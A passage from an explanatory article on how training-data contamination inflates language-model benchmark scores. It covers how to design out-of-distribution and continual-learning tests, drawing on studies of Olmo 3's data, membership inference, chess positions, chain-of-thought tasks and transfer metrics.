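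Highly similar texts may only share a topic, so the researchers next checked whether the matches were semantic duplicates. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, and for each of Olmo's five data sets, they asked a language model to judge 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1%. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that the first model had accepted.

Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for every MBPP item and 75.9% of CodeForces items, but they found no duplicates of MuSR items in the text they searched. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, including at least 70% of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think direct training on the test probably explains the increase. The Olmo team has since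 fixed the error.

The researchers also ran published filters on the duplicate pairs. The best, a method from GPT-4's developers, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and no filter removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These rates may be low partly because the Olmo team's own filter had probably already removed the easiest cases, but they still show that string filters can leave many duplicates in the data.

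Spiesberger and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. This is less certain for CodeForces, because a test item counts as contaminated if any one of its candidates does, so rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts would find a false duplicate for 63% of test items if it checked 100 candidates for each. The second judge guards against this, but the hand-labelled check had only 23 CodeForces pairs in each category, too few to rule out such an error rate. The judges' instructions were also looser than the definition, and allowed the second judge to accept a training problem that supplied a significant insight for a major part of the test problem.

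Under a stricter count that uses only the closest match, 28.4% of CodeForces items and about 90% of MBPP items have a duplicate. The finding for MBPP is secure, but the figure for CodeForces depends heavily on how close a match has to be.

### What copies and equivalents do to a score

Contamination matters only if it changes the result. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether it does in a controlled experiment, pretraining small models (34 to 344 million weights) on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models solved almost nothing with ten copies or fewer, but their scores rose sharply to the maximum at around 100 copies.

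The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, so the copies had taught the models the answers but no general method. But the uncontaminated models solved only about 0.04% of the reworded problems. Models this small were unlikely to learn competition mathematics from any source, and a larger model might learn more from the same copies.

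The loss revealed contamination that the scores hid. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test set to

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where R is the number of copies and C the amount of computation used in training. C₀ and α are fitted values, and E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The floor was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a lower loss than the clean floor, which no amount of clean training should have allowed. That conclusion assumes the fitted curve holds far beyond the sizes they trained, but the direct comparison of losses doesn't depend on it.

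They also fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered test loss for models trained on few copies of the test but raised it for models trained on more than ten, because fine-tuning overwrote the memorised solutions. Yet on altered problems that were in no model's training data, loss fell in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were getting better at the task while their benchmark results got worse. In a continual-learning test, a drop on an old benchmark may therefore mean that the model has lost memorised answers rather than the ability to solve the problems.

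Training on semantic duplicates of test items affects a model differently from training on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either the original items or rewritten equivalents, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5. Each mystery in the MuSR benchmark was generated from a hidden tree of facts, so they rewrote it by writing a new story from the same tree or by changing branches that didn't affect the solution. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves.

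They also trained on texts whose embeddings were close to the benchmark's but that weren't duplicates, and scored the model on a related benchmark as a control. The table shows percentages of correct answers. Where they used several kinds of equivalent, it shows the kind with the best result on the trained half, except for MuSR, where it shows the most heavily changed stories.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After equivalents: trained half / other half | After similar texts | Control: before / after equivalents |
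|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 68.6 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, equivalents helped as much as exact copies, and the model improved equally on mysteries it had not trained on. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied items, while equivalents helped with both halves of the benchmark. Similar texts helped little or hurt performance, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gains. ZebraLogic is harder to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo's training data.

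Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation *shallow* when a gain extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. If contamination produces shallow generalisation, removing the duplicated items doesn't repair the benchmark, because the score on the remaining items has risen too.

These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain. To set a more realistic proportion, the researchers started from the finding that 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP item, which is 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. They trained three models on this set and, separately, on the clean one. The scores below are for the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

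| Model | Clean training | With equivalents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, but Olmo's is the weakest. Olmo had shown no gain after five passes, and about half of the final gap appeared because the clean model got worse. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%, and the clean Olmo model scored barely above that.

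The experiment's contamination rate is also less natural than the word "realistic" suggests. The rate, 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts for each item, comes from easy Python exercises (MBPP) and not from the murder mysteries (MuSR), which had no duplicates in the data searched. Because equivalents of all 125 mysteries were added at once, they made up 5% of the training set. At the stated rate, each MBPP item would have 140,000 duplicates among the roughly 350 million texts, but an appendix reports only "tens to one hundred", which may count only the candidates that the judge examined. The experiment shows that a small number of equivalents per item can raise scores on other items, but not how much contamination has raised the published scores of any commercial model.

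### Whether learning from an equivalent problem is real generalisation

Teachers set exercises so that students will learn a method from one problem and apply it to another. It seems odd to call it contamination when a language model does the same.

The duplicates partly support this objection. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of them by type. Among the CodeForces pairs, 63.2% had different problem statements that the same algorithm would solve, and 25.2% were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language. For MBPP, the figures were 42.9% and 21.5%.

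One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching task in Olmo's data is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but the solver must first think of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, which is a real but modest achievement. In another pair, both tasks are to find the volume of a sphere, and a model only needs to recall the formula.

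If a model has learned a transferable method, it should also do better on other tests that call for it. The control benchmarks were meant to check this, but two of the three were poor choices. For MuSR, the researchers used True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may not show a modest improvement. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, which asks science questions, and the equivalents hadn't improved ZebraLogic scores anyway.

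The third control, HumanEval, is another set of Python exercises and a much better match for MBPP. After training on MBPP equivalents, Olmo's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Training on exact copies of MBPP items gave no such benefit. So the best of the three controls suggests real transfer. The evidence for shallow generalisation comes mostly from MuSR, and even there one of the Qwen models improved modestly on True Detective. The MuSR gain may also depend partly on which model wrote the worked reasoning, since scores after training were about four or five points lower with GPT-4.1 mini than with Claude Opus 4.5.

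Training on equivalents can therefore teach a useful skill, as the objection says, but the benchmark is still not an OOD test. Someone choosing a model to write routine Python may not care how many examples it needed to learn a method, but a problem whose method was in the training data shows little about whether the model can work out a method it was never shown. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably try to bring every common task into the training distribution. They ask only that people then stop treating the score as if the test and training data were separate.

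### What outsiders can find out

The most direct approach is to ask the model. *Membership inference* means using a model's outputs to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. The basic idea is that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. However, it also assigns high probability to text that is simply predictable, so the better methods compare the target with a reference model that has not seen the text:

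score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d),

where L is the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of document d.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this method under unusually good conditions. They repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. They used the Allen Institute's released model as the reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

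After a single exposure, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of the main set of pairs. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the method caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, and a more refined version caught 8.8%. Methods without a reference model did little better than chance. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the basic method would flag about 8 of those 200 and about 998 of the others.

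Repetition makes training data easier to detect. When the researchers inserted scientific papers 2, 4 and 8 times, the method caught 14%, 41% and 79% of them, although each estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. The method also caught about half of the short posts from a question-and-answer site when the researchers set the threshold for that site alone. Training data is also easier to detect in fine-tuned models than in pretrained ones, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025).

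Training on a whole collection is easier to detect than training on a single item. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the trace of a single item weakens as models train on more data with fewer repetitions, so researchers have begun to pool the evidence from many items. Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time with 13 matched pairs, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A benchmark has hundreds of items, which may be enough for such a test, but the tester would also need matching items that the model had certainly never seen, a closely related reference model and the target model's token probabilities. Outsiders rarely have all of these for a commercial model.

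Training on similar text also makes membership tests harder to interpret. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data still gained 0.0421 per token, because the model had trained on other papers like them. Inserting a paper added only 0.0232 more. Without matched comparison items, a tester could mistake training on similar documents for training on the test itself. A negative result wouldn't show that the test was new to the model either, because membership tests detect traces of particular text and can miss semantic duplicates, which express the same content in different words.

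A *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model has little or no information, gives a rougher answer. Developers often state one, and outsiders can estimate it by asking about dated events or by measuring how well the model predicts successive monthly versions of the same web page. The estimate may not hold for the whole training set, because fine-tuning data can be newer than pretraining text and an update can move the date. A cutoff is also little help in judging whether a problem is new to the model if the problem has older equivalents. For example, a programming exercise written after the cutoff may use an algorithm that has been in textbooks for decades.

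The remaining evidence is what developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the least transparent areas, although the project also changed its questions and added companies in 2025. A tester can use the index to see which developers are worth asking, but a high score doesn't mean that anyone has checked the data for a particular test.

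The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. On the official template, providers list the main data sets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they trained on user data or on text from other models. A tester could learn from this that a developer had collected data from a programming-contest site, but the summary wouldn't list individual problems. Even with a complete list, the tester would have to search for equivalent problems, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo's training data.

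## Designing an out-of-distribution test when the training data is unknown

A tester who can't inspect a model's training data can still choose items that are probably new to the model. The table lists seven ways to do this, ordered from the strongest evidence that the items are new to the weakest.

| Design | Why the items should be new | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model on chosen data | The tester knows everything in the training data | The result may not hold for large models |
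| Measure distance from an open corpus | A search of the corpus finds nothing close | Terabytes of storage, and few models have open data |
| Grade items by likely familiarity | Rare items are less likely to have been in the data | Rare items differ from common ones in other ways |
| Use problems written after the cutoff | They did not exist during training | They go out of date, and may have older equivalents |
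| Keep a private test set | Nobody has published it | Outsiders can't check it, and each use risks a leak |
| Alter familiar problems | The remembered answer is now wrong | Most of the problem is still familiar |
| Infer novelty from other models | Similar models find the items atypical | Atypical items may just be harder |

### Training a small model on chosen data

A tester can pick the training data, train a model from random weights and test it on something the data left out. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with typos. They trained a model with 25 million weights on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote, which should contain practically no spelling mistakes. They then tested it on other stories, with one-character typos in a varying share of the words. The model processed text one character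 at a time, so a typo couldn't also change how the software split a word into tokens.

The researchers measured activity inside the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Here it turned 512 numbers into 4,096 possible features. It learns by minimising

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x is the internal state, z the strength of each feature, D the matrix that turns features back into a state, and λ the penalty for using many features. When every word had a typo, the stories activated nearly 30% more features than clean stories did, and the number rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelt words.

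Suresh and colleagues combine an autoencoder's active features and its reconstruction error into a score for each input. A tester who has the model's weights could use this score as some evidence that an input is novel, without searching the training data. The score can show that the model processes unfamiliar text differently, but not whether it handles that text well.

They also put typos into MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and gave it to larger models. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Web text is full of typos, so there is much less reason here to think the inputs were new to the models. The loss also isn't proportional to the share of words with typos. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when the share was 5% and only 6 more when it rose to 75%.

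Zhao, Tan and colleagues used the same approach in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. They invented a miniature language with two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model had to apply two operations in a row and write the result of each.

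The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on pairs of operations from the training data. In one test, the training data covered three of the four possible pairs, and the researchers tested the models on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. The models got 0.01% of these chains right. Their intermediate steps were always correct, but they then finished as if they had been given a familiar pair. When the test included an operation that never appeared in the training data, they scored 0%.

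The 0% is less informative than the 0.01% because a model that has never trained on an operation has had no way to learn what its symbol means. A person in the same position would fail too. In the test on the fourth pair, the models had trained on the operation as both a first and a second step, so a missing fact doesn't explain the 0.01%.

Another condition shows why the tester should score the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Some models trained on one order of the two operations were tested on the reverse order. They got every intermediate step wrong, but their answers were all correct because both orders give the same final string. A tester who scored only the answers would have reported perfect OOD generalisation.

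Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training distribution and breaks down outside it. They support this with a theorem. If the loss never exceeds B, R̂ is the average loss on n training items, and P and Q are the training and test distributions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f; Q) ≤ R̂(f) + 2B·TV(P, Q) + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of items. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. The theorem limits how badly a model can do when P and Q are close, but it doesn't imply that a model will do badly when they are far apart. TV is 1 in the test on the fourth pair, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below some number larger than 2B. Every model meets that bound, including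 a perfect one, so the case for a "mirage" depends on the experiments.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) avoids the missing-fact problem. Its task has five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates from it. One kind of training set includes a chosen operation in single-step exercises but leaves it out of all longer chains. The researchers then test chains of up to nine steps. A model that can do the single steps but fails on the chains has trouble combining them. However, the model they train, Qwen3-4B, had already been through ordinary pretraining, and programmers often reverse lists and remove duplicates, so the test chains are less certain to be new to it than to a model trained from scratch.

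Wrong answers can also reveal what a small model learned. *It Ain't That Bad* (2024) trained a small language model on 10,000 three-digit additions. The model scored almost 100% on new three-digit additions and 0% on additions with longer numbers. It ignored everything beyond the last three digits of each number, treating 1349 + 2705 as 349 + 705. The researchers had padded the training numbers with zeros, so ignoring the extra positions had always given the right answer in training.

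### Measuring distance from an open corpus

With a larger model whose data is public, the tester can search the data for anything close to each test item. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a text t as its distance from the nearest document d in the corpus C:

novelty(t) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(t), φ(d))],

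where φ turns a text into an embedding. They applied this to text that models had written, but a tester could apply it to test questions.

Their models were SmolLM and SmolLM2, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. They cut the full pretraining corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, retrieved the 100 chunks closest to each text, and used a second model to compare those chunks with the text in more detail. The researchers have published the embeddings and search index, which take up about 20 terabytes, so a tester who uses these models doesn't have to build them again.

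A raw similarity score is hard to interpret because it varies with the length and subject of the text. Davydov and colleagues therefore divide it by the median score of human writing that was not in the corpus. A result of 1 means a text is as close to the corpus as new human writing typically is, and a higher result means it is closer. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human-written passage, and higher when it wrote without one.

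Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to the corpus than correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers point out that there are a limited number of ways to write out a correct solution. A single cutoff for all subjects would therefore wrongly mark many mathematics items as familiar, so a tester should compare them with other mathematics items.

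Davydov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models wrote more novel text, but their index covered only the pretraining data. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, so the text could still be close to something in the fine-tuning data. Some of the novelty may also be error. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model said that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, while its instruction-tuned version warned of a blockage and scored 0.51. Both answers were marked correct, although the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system.

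The tester still has to read the nearest matches, because close texts may share only a topic, as the search for semantic duplicates in Olmo's data showed.

### Grading items by likely familiarity

Commercial models have no open corpus, but in some subjects a public record gives a good idea of what is common. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players to build three sets of 500 positions:

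- Within-distribution positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in the database, mostly in well-known openings.
- Near-distribution positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. None were in the database, but they still looked like the early part of a game.
- Out-of-distribution positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The table shows how often the move was illegal. The models gave each move in two notations, and the GPT-5 figures are for a different notation from the other models' figures.

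| Model | Within | Near | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The legal moves got worse too. Chess programs use centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, to measure how much a bad move weakens a player's position. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 9 centipawns in familiar positions, 70 in near-distribution ones and 186 in random ones.

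Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are harder to apply in some positions than in others. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, so ignoring check would rarely lead a model to make an illegal move in a familiar position. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions in which it was in check. Its rate in the other random positions, calculated from the paper's other figures, was only 0.9%.

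That result looks more like a specific weakness in detecting or responding to check than a general failure to follow the rules. But that weakness doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o's illegal moves outside check also rose, from 32.7% in near-distribution positions to 51.7% in random ones.

The response format affected Claude's result. Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 40% of its answers on random positions reached the limit because it wrote out its reasoning first, against the instructions. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves on random positions from 72.0% to 54.3%. The remaining positions may have been easier, so 54.3% isn't a corrected score, but the limit could have contributed to the higher rate.

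The near-distribution set is the most useful part of the design. Its positions were new, but they had nearly all their pieces and were rarely in check. The models with little reasoning still did worse on them. A tester in another field could do the same by including items that are rare but otherwise ordinary.

### New, private and altered problems

A problem written after a model's cutoff can't have been in its training data, if the stated cutoff is right. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent for its training. As they added more errors to the prompts, its performance fell abruptly on the poem and gradually on the news text. This is only one pair of texts, which differ in genre as well as age.

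Programming contests are a good source for larger tests because they publish new problems on known dates, along with the entrants' results. The tester can compare a model's scores on problems from the same contest published before and after its training cutoff. If human entrants found the two sets equally hard, a sharp fall in the model's score at the cutoff suggests that it remembered the older solutions. The tester must replace the problems whenever a newer model comes out, and a new problem may still be equivalent to an old one.

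A test set stays useful for longer if it is private, because unpublished items can't spread into training data through web pages. The tester may still unknowingly write a problem that already exists elsewhere. A commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives the items whenever someone tests it. For this reason, ARC Prize describes the set behind its official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, as only semi-private. Outsiders can't check a secret set for mistakes, so the tester could publish a few sample items and have an independent reviewer check the rest.

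Altering a familiar problem takes less work. Suppose the answer to a well-known puzzle about how long two trains take to meet is three hours. The tester changes one train's speed so that the answer becomes four. A model that still answers three has probably recalled the original instead of working out the answer. Most of the problem is still familiar, though, so a correct answer shows only that the model can apply a known method to new numbers.

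Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks with a milder kind of alteration. They made small changes to each prompt that a person would ignore, at increasing strengths. They collected three answers at each strength and defined a model's *sensitivity* as its largest drop in performance from one strength to the next. The idea is that a memorised answer depends on the prompt's exact wording, so a small change can suddenly stop a model from producing it.

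As the idea predicts, StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems included in the model's training data. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Researchers had often suspected contamination in Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, but sensitivity there was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks.

The method can't identify memorisation by itself. Djiré and colleagues note that high sensitivity may also mean the model never learned the material well enough to handle a variation. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that does badly on the original prompts has little performance to lose. The changes also don't alter the right answer, so a model that still recognises the problem can answer correctly from memory.

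### Inferring novelty in a closed model

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to find out-of-distribution images for models whose training data is secret. They took photographs from public collections, including street scenes for self-driving cars, and used two open models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. If the match was weak, or another object's name matched better, they counted the image and name as an out-of-distribution pair. Typical cases are a minor object in the background or a familiar object in an unusual form. They put pairs flagged by only one model into a simple set and pairs flagged by both into a hard set.

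The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains a certain object, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 91.95% on ordinary pairs, 73.37% on the simple set and 65.13% on the hard set. The Gemini model tested scored 91.12%, 71.78% and 63.54% respectively.

These figures show that the models often miss objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 also match poorly. To show that the images are out of distribution, Lin and colleagues estimate how much similar data appears in the training sets of open models, and report negligible overlap for 49 of 50. For closed models, they rely on the drop in score, which is similar to that of open models.

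That argument is circular. If a low score is the evidence that an item is out of distribution, the test can never show that a closed model generalises well, because a high score would suggest that the items were familiar. The researchers used the same reasoning to build the benchmark. They tried using one to four scoring models and chose two, partly because the tested models did worst on the resulting items. They took this as a sign that the items better matched what was unfamiliar to the models. But small, half-hidden bicycles would produce the same results even if the training data contained thousands of them, because they are hard to see.

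### When new items are also harder

New items may be harder as well as less familiar, and this can affect every design in the table. A tester can check whether the new items are harder by giving both sets to skilled people.

Suppose a model scores 90% on familiar problems and 60% on new ones, and skilled people score the same. The new problems are harder for people by the same amount, so the model's lower score gives no reason to think that it relied on memory. The matching scores don't prove that the model generalises as people do, since the two may be failing on different problems for different reasons.

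Now suppose the people score 90% on both sets. Difficulty for people no longer explains the fall, and something about the new problems affects the model in particular. A simple measure is

excess fall = (M_old − M_new) − (H_old − H_new),

where M is the model's score and H the people's. It is 30 − 30 = 0 points in the first case and 30 − 0 = 30 in the second. If the people had fallen to 80%, it would be 20.

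The comparison is reliable only if both sets of scores are. The margin of error on the model's 30-point fall is about 11 points with 100 items in each set, and about 23 points with 25. The people need the same instructions as the model and a reasonable amount of time, and they should know the subject without having practised the familiar items. Scores near 100% or near the level expected from guessing also hide differences in difficulty.

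Pleiss and colleagues had no human scores for their chess positions, and they accept that people might also choose worse moves in unfamiliar positions. They think people would still follow the rules, and cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for a double check in an unfamiliar notation and made errors less than 1% of the time, though that task was simpler. They also ran Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing itself. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets. Leela is an imperfect control for difficulty because random positions would be unusual for it as well.

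Some tasks are hard for people but easy for a computer program, and vice versa, so a check based on the model is also useful. The tester can train a copy of the model on some of the new items and score it on the rest. If it quickly reaches 90%, the items were within its ability and the original drop in score came from a lack of practice with them. Zhao and colleagues' models passed this check, learning the new pairs of operations when about 0.015% of the further training data was of the new kind. With a commercial model, the tester may have to rely on human scores alone.

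### What a pass or a failure supports

A pass is evidence that the model can handle the particular shift the tester chose, and the evidence is stronger the surer the tester is that the items were new. If a small model trained on known data had passed Zhao and colleagues' test on the fourth pair, there would have been little doubt that it could combine operations. The same score from a commercial model on newly written problems is weaker evidence, because its training data may have included a similar problem. The tester can search the web for close matches and check whether the model scores about as well on rare items as on common ones.

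A failure shows that the model didn't solve the items under the conditions of the test. Before concluding that it can't generalise, the tester should look for more ordinary causes.

A model can fail an out-of-distribution test because it is missing a fact. If it fails a problem about an unfamiliar card game, the tester can ask it to state the rules, then repeat the problem with the rules in the prompt. If it now succeeds, the model lacked the rules but could reason with them once it had them.

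An unfamiliar format can also lower the score. To check for this, the tester can put familiar problems into the new format, or new problems into a familiar one, and see which change lowers the score. This comparison wouldn't have revealed the effect of the 1,024-token limit in the chess study, because none of Claude's answers on familiar positions reached it. It is therefore also worth reading a sample of the failed answers and repeating the test with a higher limit.

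If the failure remains after these checks and skilled people do well on the same items, it is good evidence that the model's ability doesn't extend to that shift. It doesn't show how the model would handle other shifts. A model that can't find legal moves in a random chess position may still be good at applying tax rules to an unusual household.

### Whether results from small models carry over to large ones

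The strongest designs use models far smaller than the ones people want to know about. *It Ain't That Bad* argues for applying the results to larger models. It cites work from 2022 in which larger models were no better at generalising to longer problems, and its own results held as the researchers made their models larger. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on their miniature language and saw the same pattern.

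Pleiss and colleagues are more cautious, because language models can behave differently at larger scale. An operation that is new to a small model trained on one exercise may be routine for a large one. The large model's training data probably includes the 13-place alphabet shift, which is a well-known cipher, and many examples of people doing the same thing twice.

The experiments with larger pretrained models don't settle this. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of patterns can make a model worse at tasks it could do before, as with the X-ray classifier that did worse at hospital C after training on hospital B. So a fine-tuned model might fail on a new pair of operations because the fine-tuning taught it to expect only the old ones. Longer reasoning can also greatly change the results, as in the chess study, where it cut GPT-5's illegal moves on random positions from 65.0% to 12.4%.

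Small models are most useful for finding out how a failure happens, so that a tester can look for it in a large model. From the arithmetic study, a tester can predict that a model with the same failure would answer 1349 + 2705 with 1054 instead of 4054. If a large model gave answers like that on long sums, it would probably be using the same shortcut. If it got sums like this one right, the small model's failure would be no reason to doubt the large model's addition.

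## Designing a continual-learning test that separates learning from prior skill

The risk in an out-of-distribution test is that the model has seen the items before. A continual-learning test is meant to have the system learn from the items, so the risk is instead that it could already solve them. A rising score doesn't rule this out, because the later items may be easier.

### Measures based on an accuracy matrix

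The older measures are calculated from a table of accuracies. Suppose a system learns three tasks in order, and the tester scores it on all three after each one. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after training on task i, and let R(0, j) be its accuracy on task j before any training.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
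| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row, (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.77.

*Backward transfer* compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after training on it. For K tasks,

BWT = [1/(K−1)] Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)), for k from 1 to K−1.

The average change in score on tasks 1 and 2 is [(0.60 − 0.90) + (0.80 − 0.88)] / 2 = −0.19. The negative value means forgetting, because the system lost 30 percentage points on task 1 and 8 on task 2.

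*Forward transfer* is the effect of the earlier tasks on a task the system hasn't trained on yet:

FWT = [1/(K−1)] Σ (R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)), for k from 2 to K.

This comes to [(0.30 − 0.25) + (0.35 − 0.25)] / 2 = 0.075, so the earlier tasks helped a little. The formula uses only each task's score immediately before training on it, so the result doesn't reflect task 3's earlier fall from 0.25 to 0.20 after the first round of training.

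*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies both transfer measures to language models. It treats forward transfer as the more informative of the two, because a system can't raise its forward transfer score by fitting the current task while getting worse at the others.

A capable model might score 0.85 on all three tasks from the start and never change. Its average accuracy would be 0.85 and its backward transfer 0, both better than the learner's, although it learned nothing. Its forward transfer would also be 0, but a tester who reported only the first two numbers would rank it above the learner. Reporting R(k, k) − R(0, k), the improvement on each task from training on it, would reveal the difference. This improvement averages about 0.65 for the learner and 0 for the capable model. It should be reported alongside backward transfer in any case, because a system may forget little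 only because it learned little.

Prior skill is a common problem in testing language models, because they start with some skill at almost any task a tester can write down. Some systems also learn while in use, so they can learn from the checks themselves. The tester can avoid this by scoring a copy of the system and then discarding the copy.

### Tasks that prior skill cannot solve

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to build tasks that a capable model would do badly on without experience. The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems, with 301 in total. Each task has to meet three criteria.

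- Headroom: any system should start well below the maximum score, so what there is to learn must be specific to the task and not available from general training.
- Shared latent structure: the problems have something in common that nobody states, such as the conventions of a database or the habits of a poker opponent.
- A learning mechanism: earlier problems must produce observations, such as error messages or test failures, that help with later ones.

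Two authors checked each task. Two or three specialists in its subject then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems could be reused, and whether performance should measurably improve.

In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. Asawa and colleagues obscured the table and column names and made the product groups inconsistent. Prices for electronics are in whole cents, for instance, while the other two groups use dollars. For each question, the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

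r = 1 − (queries used / 15).

One question is how many verified purchases were made in electronics. A system that has already found the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while a system starting from scratch might need three and score 0.80.

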